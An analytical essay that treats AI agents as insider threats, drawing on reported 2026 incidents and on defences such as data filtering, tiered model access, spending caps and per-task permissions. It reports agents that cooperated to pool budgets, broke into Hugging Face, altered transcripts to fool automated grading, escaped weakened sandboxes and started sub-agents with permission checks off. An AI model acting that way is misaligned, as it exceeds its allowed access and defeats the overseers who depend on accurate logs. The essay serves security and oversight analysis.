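Each agent in the ExploitGym tests had a fixed computing budget, and the budgets varied widely. OpenAI found that the incident was driven mainly by agents using exceptionally high reasoning effort, so smaller budgets would probably have reduced its scale.

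But once the agents cooperated, a limit on each agent no longer limited the group. If a company allows each of 700 agents $100 of computing, together they have $70,000 for a shared plan. At OpenAI, agents with little left to spend were especially useful for risky experiments. Wijk and colleagues describe other agents that recruited them for these experiments because they had little to lose.

An AI insider's employer pays its costs in any case, so its budget is whatever the employer gives it. An AI system that has to find its own money is in a much weaker position, as the phone number episode suggests.

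### Records that investigators can replay

An AI agent normally leaves a transcript of its commands, often with its written reasoning, whereas nobody has a minute-by-minute account of what Bruce Ivins did in his laboratory in 2001. Investigators who have the same model can also rerun it from the same point to see whether it would act the same way.

Transcripts make it much easier to find out what happened, but they limit harm only if a person or software reads them in time. Anthropic identified all three of its incidents the day after it started looking, though the earliest had happened in April and its transcripts had been available since then.

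The roughly 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI also had gaps. Most were missing a little of the agent's activity, and they gave no time for individual actions. In about 7% of them, Wijk and colleagues found places where an agent had made the transcript show a different command from the one it ran. All the examples they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic marking, not people. The investigators could not rule out subtler tampering. Many agents tried to rewrite their past transcripts, but the investigators found none that succeeded.

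Replaying was also impossible because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model even from its own researchers. The investigators could not read everything themselves, so they used about $400,000 of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents go through the material, which came to well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to accept the view of events in the transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack.

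Records of what they do deter people because they fear prison and disgrace. Martin and Mercer observe that it is unclear whether an AI system can be held accountable in a meaningful sense. The people who run the system can be held accountable, which gives them a reason to read its transcripts.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for limiting power

The remaining limits lie mostly outside the model, which is consistent with *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay separates capability, meaning what a system can do, from power, meaning its ability to change the world around it.

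1. A system may be very good at many tasks and still do no harm if it has no way to act on the results.

2. People and organisations decide what a system may reach, spend and approve. They will usually want to see it work reliably where little is at stake before they trust it with more.

3. Society should therefore put its effort into limiting power, with tools such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes, because trying to hold back capability is both harder and less useful.

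4. As machines do more of the work, more of people's jobs will consist of controlling the machines.

In a slide presentation, Narayanan predicts that most tasks will come to be about specifying what AI should do and controlling it, a change he compares to the industrial revolution. According to the critical outline in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply this account to "superintelligent" AI, an idea they consider incoherent in its usual form.

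A capable AI system can gain access that nobody gave it. An insider's real access is what the employer grants plus any extra access the insider's skill can gain.

If w(S) is close to zero, Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because more skill cannot ease the access limit. If w(S) is large, every gain in skill loosens the access limit, so the insider's power can grow even if the employer holds A constant. The disagreement is mostly about the size of w(S), which depends on the defences as much as on the model.

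In AISI's most serious case, the AI system gained no access because the maintainer refused. Anthropic's models needed little skill to gain a good deal of access at the organisations they broke into, because the passwords were weak. OpenAI's agents gained a large amount of access, although the company had meant to isolate them. After it rebuilt the service they had abused, they were back on the internet by 8 July.

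Some of the evidence favours Narayanan and Kapoor. The attacks that people stopped ended when somebody withdrew power by cancelling credentials, ending runs or refusing approval. OpenAI already had controls that it was not using in these tests. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, blames management in its title, which is fair because OpenAI ran the tests without its own monitors.

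The second step of their argument holds up less well. It relies on a period in which a system proves itself before anyone trusts it with much, but all three incidents happened during that period, in testing. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. Testing is a safe way to discover that a model is dangerous only if the test setup contains the model.

It is still better to limit an agent's power, because an agent whose credentials no longer work can't do harm on that system, however clever it is. But organisations need to keep reviewing those limits. AISI admits that it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgment as models improved.

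### "Functionally indistinguishable" in kind, but in size?

Pistillo and colleagues claim that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind, and the incidents support this for the kinds of harm involved. Agents stole credentials, copied private data, planted malicious code and lied to a person in their way. Pistillo and colleagues' definition ignores intent, so it would cover even a model that mistakes the real world for an exercise.

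The harm an insider does is roughly the rate at which they do damage multiplied by the time before somebody stops them. Ana Montes spied at a low rate for 16 years. If she had passed on one page each working day, a rate made up for illustration, she would have passed on about 4,000 pages. At 500 words to a page, that is about 2.7 million tokens, which a model could read for about $13 at a price of $5 per million tokens. An agent with her access could gather all of those pages in an hour.

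An AI system that misused its access would still have to get the material out of a closed network and to somebody who wanted it. It would probably leave a fuller trail than Ana Montes, who took reports home by memorizing them. AISI shut down its tests within an hour of the alert. Nobody could have stopped Montes that fast, because she was hard to find.

An AI insider could do much more harm than a human one where the damage is quick, such as deleting or copying data, and nobody is watching. It could do less where the plan needs years of trust, a physical errand or a decision that only a person is allowed to make. The AI agents in the 2026 incidents caused far less damage than Jérôme Kerviel did at Société Générale, but they had almost no authorised access. Pistillo and colleagues are concerned with models on classified military networks, and no public incident shows what one of those would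 do.

The comparison between human insiders and AI agents is most misleading about timing. A security officer who reviews an employee's conduct every few months may eventually catch a spy like Ana Montes, but an officer who reviewed an AI agent on the same schedule would learn only what it had already taken.

### Defenders have the same systems

AI can help an organisation check job applicants, summarise access logs and spot unusual behaviour, as Martin and Mercer note. The best sign of what it could do against an AI insider comes from OpenAI, whose software reads its agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says the current version, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But this test was done in hindsight, after OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this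 kind of behaviour.

Hugging Face could not see the agents' reasoning. Platformer reports that the company also could not use the leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones instead. It says the US government had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before release. The attackers were running without those restrictions.

These incidents do not show whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, because none involved two sides making full use of comparable systems. But they suggest that the advantage depends on who runs the agent. An employer that runs its own agents can read their reasoning, log every command and shut them all down. When a dishonest employee uses an AI system at home on a private account, the employer sees only what reaches its own network, and the model's supplier sees only the questions.

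## Can an organisation set a limit on an AI system by design?

An employer that runs its own AI agents can shut them down when something goes wrong. It can also decide beforehand how much they will be able to do, a choice that employers never had to make about people. A clerk needs sleep without the bank having to arrange it, and a manager with a deadline can't remove that need. An AI system has a comparable limit only if somebody chooses it, gives up some useful work for it and keeps it in place once it becomes inconvenient.

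A limit set by design can apply to what an AI system knows, how much work it does or what it can access. Developers control most of what a model knows, but an ordinary company can set the other two limits itself because it controls the system's budget and permissions.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A person who has never studied virology can't explain how to make a virus more infectious. Developers can give a model the same gap in knowledge by removing text on the subject before they train it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with a two-step filter, using specialist biology questions as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons.

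1. A program searched every document for words on a list drawn from 24,453 specialist biology documents. About 92% of the training documents passed this check and stayed in.

2. A small language model read the rest and decided which ones covered the dangerous topics. This took less than 1% of the computing power that training used.

The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every document that failed the word check, about 8% of the main training text. O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. On specialist biology, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. The filter worked less well on ordinary multiple-choice questions, perhaps because models can pick up clues by comparing the options.

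O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and most of the knowledge still did not return. Methods that suppress knowledge after training failed more than ten times sooner. This retraining took only two chips and 17 hours, so the researchers don't claim that the models could resist a determined attacker forever. They think good text would be harder to get than computing power.

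But filtered models can still use information in text they are given. They did well on a test of 1,000 questions when given a passage containing the answer. An insider at a laboratory may have such passages in a shared folder. A further technique, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics, kept models from using such passages. None of the defences held when extra training was combined with supplied text.

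Developers who keep a model's weights private could make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest storing the dangerous knowledge in a database that the model can access only for trusted users. User permissions could then control whether the model can use that knowledge.

Filtering also removes harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the target text, but 56 of every 100 documents it flagged were harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists high cost and damage to the quality of the training data as drawbacks. The bigger problem is that fraud and theft by most insiders would rely on the same skills as their jobs. A model that had never read about bookkeeping couldn't forge accounts, but it couldn't do an accounts department's ordinary work either. Filtering is therefore better suited to rare specialist knowledge that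 most employers never need.

Filtering training data is the limit a company can set that comes closest to human ignorance, because nobody can lift it by changing a setting. It has to be done early because, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. The same paper reports that most leading developers do some basic filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published exactly what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer model, says its developers had filtered out sexual content and personal data and would add filters for individual harms in future.

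### One model with two sets of safeguards

Developers can also train a model on everything and restrict what some users can do with it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model with identical weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains how Fable, the public version, handles requests about hacking. A small program reads signals inside the model during every conversation. If it flags a conversation, a separate AI model decides whether to block the exchange. Blocked requests usually go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Fable performs almost exactly as that model does on hacking tasks. Anthropic provides Mythos to vetted users. With its safeguards off, Mythos wrote a working attack on Firefox's JavaScript engine in 245 of 250 attempts, though the test left out some of the browser's other defences.

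OpenAI similarly divides access to GPT-6 Astra. The public version can review and repair code but refuses to write demonstration attacks, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A small group of testers got the full abilities first.

To a user, Fable looks like a specialist who doesn't know about hacking, but it has the skill and software blocks access to it. Anthropic says that getting past its safeguards is extremely difficult but possible. In tests that used known tricks for getting forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, somebody who tried eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real tricks are not independent, and OpenAI has further checks behind the refusals, so the true odds should be lower.

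The restrictions also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI warns that its checks may stop honest work, including work with no obvious connection to security. The experience of the consulting firm Booz Allen suggests what an organisation without full access misses. One of its analysts used an earlier Mythos model to review eight working systems in 12 days, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Booz Allen says that a review of that size used to take a larger team several months. A dishonest analyst with the same ability would be a serious insider risk.

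That risk is growing because more organisations now have the restricted models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group that protected critical software. In October it opened applications to other security teams at three levels of access, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). By the end of November the users included Interact Software, which makes company intranets, according to its *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program* (2026). They also included signageOS, which manages more than 180,000 connected display devices, according to invidis' *Cybersecurity* (2026). Vetting an organisation doesn't show whether every member of its security team is honest.

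The public version has loosened too. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before. This may well be true, since the earlier ones blocked many harmless requests, but the drop in blocks doesn't show whether the filter became more accurate or more permissive.

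Commercial pressure favours wider access. OpenAI sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Defenders also have good reason to want access, since organisations in Anthropic's pilot reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months. Anthropic has not published how serious these flaws were or how many the organisations fixed.

### Capping the amount of work

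An employer can limit an agent's spending, the length of each session and the number of instances that run at once. Together these limits substitute for a person's limited working hours and inability to do many tasks at once. Computing already costs money, but a budget cap sets a fixed limit on how much of it an agent can use.

Low caps on the number of agents prevent much useful work. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that an Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 build a prototype operating system by coordinating more than 1,000 agents around the clock for eight days. If all of them had worked throughout, the job would have taken 800 days with a limit of ten agents.

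A high cap can still be useful if it leaves little spare capacity. Suppose a firm's agents do work that would take people 400 hours a day, and someone turns them to the 2,000-hour plan from the earlier example, every part of which they can do.

| Cap | Spare capacity | Time to finish the plan |
|---|---|---|
| None, and the agents drop all other work | 400 hours a day | 5 working days |
| 10% above the assigned work | 40 hours a day | 50 working days |
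| 2% above the assigned work | 8 hours a day | 250 working days, about a year |

The tightest cap slows the agents to the pace of one full-time employee. It would also cut off any legitimate job that took slightly longer than planned. The agents could free more time by doing their assigned work badly, so someone still has to check its quality.

Caps don't prevent quick damage. Muneeb Akhter's alleged deletions took less than an hour, which is less than almost any session limit allows. Ending a session also does little if the agent can leave notes for the next session, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. A limit on the number of agents has to include any that an agent starts itself. In very rare cases, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 starting further agents with their permission checks switched off, apparently to finish the user's task.

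Growing use puts pressure on any fixed spending cap. Daily spending by OpenAI's 90th-percentile researchers rose from $11,000 to $23,000 in a month. A daily cap of $15,000 would not have affected them at the start, but by the end it would have stopped them about two-thirds of the way through a day's spending. A manager who sees productive people hitting the cap will probably raise it, which also leaves more room for misuse. The model's supplier has no reason to object, because it charges for every token. There seems to be no published study of how often companies raise such caps or what happens when they do.

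### Giving each task its own permissions

An AI agent reconciling two ledgers needs to read them and write a report. Per-task permissions let it do only that, and they expire when the job ends. Employers also restrict people's access on purpose, so this is partly an old safeguard.

A limit set by design also replaces one that nobody designed, the small number of files a person can open at a time. A firm might let an employee into 200 shared folders because the employee will never look at most of them. Agents often act with the permissions of the person they work for, according to Help Net Security's account of the Trellix survey. That employee's agent would then have access to all 200 folders and the time to search them.

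Narrow permissions make agents less useful because much of their value comes from working across systems. Interact Software, for instance, describes assistants that find answers and complete tasks across personnel systems, Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. It is also hard to predict what access a task will need. If a company's agents do 500 tasks a day and 2% of them need access that nobody foresaw, ten tasks a day stop and wait for a person.

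The easiest way to end the interruptions is to make an exception permanent. An agent that starts with access to three systems and gains permanent access to one more each month can reach 27 after two years, even if each exception was sensible. Permissions also have to stay separate between instances. If the instance that orders goods can pass its files and passwords to the instance that pays for them, the duties are not separated in practice.

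Agents can also get around a weak barrier themselves. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain a program. Most of the tasks could be solved only by leaving the sandbox.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used passwords or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
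| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall is large, and the weakened sandbox probably makes every figure higher than it would be in ordinary use. But Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict. More importantly, the figures measure whether a model respects a barrier that it could get past. Per-task permissions limit an insider dependably only if the system refuses requests that exceed them, whether or not the agent would respect the limit.

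Limits that an organisation builds into its AI system restrict a human insider less than they restrict the system, because an employee who can open a file can usually copy it by hand into an AI tool on a private account.

### How many companies treat AI agents as insiders

The Trellix survey and another 2026 survey gave very different answers. The research firm Ponemon Institute produced the second for DTEX, a security vendor like Trellix, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m*.

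| | Trellix | Ponemon and DTEX |
|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2026 | February 2026 |
| Respondents | 600 heads of security at companies with more than 1,000 employees | 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations |
| What respondents reported | Their definition of insider risk includes AI agents and machine identities | They class AI agents as equivalent to human insiders |
| Share | 78% | 19% |

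Most of the gap probably comes from the wording. A company can count agents among its insider risks without thinking them equivalent to employees, so a respondent could truthfully be in the 78% but not the 19%. The Trellix wording also covers machine identities, which are decades older than AI agents, so a company that had long worried about those might agree without having considered AI agents.

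The respondents also differed. Heads of security are responsible for the whole company's policy, while the Ponemon group averaged about 25 people per organisation and included many who apply rules that others wrote. Pistillo and colleagues point out that most American insider-risk rules still refer to a person, and someone who follows such a rule would say that software can't be an insider. Timing may explain some of the remaining difference between the surveys, because the attack on Hugging Face came between them.

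Both vendors benefit when companies worry about insiders, which is a reason to be careful with either figure. But their similar interest doesn't explain why the figures are so far apart.

Neither percentage measures how many companies cap their agents' spending or give them separate permissions for each task. The other answers suggest that such limits are far from universal. In the Ponemon survey, only 18% had fully built their AI policies into their insider-risk programme. In the Trellix survey, 68% said their policies did not address AI risks very well, and 52% had no insider-risk strategy in operation. If 78% count agents as an insider risk and 52% have no working strategy, at least 30% must fall into both groups.
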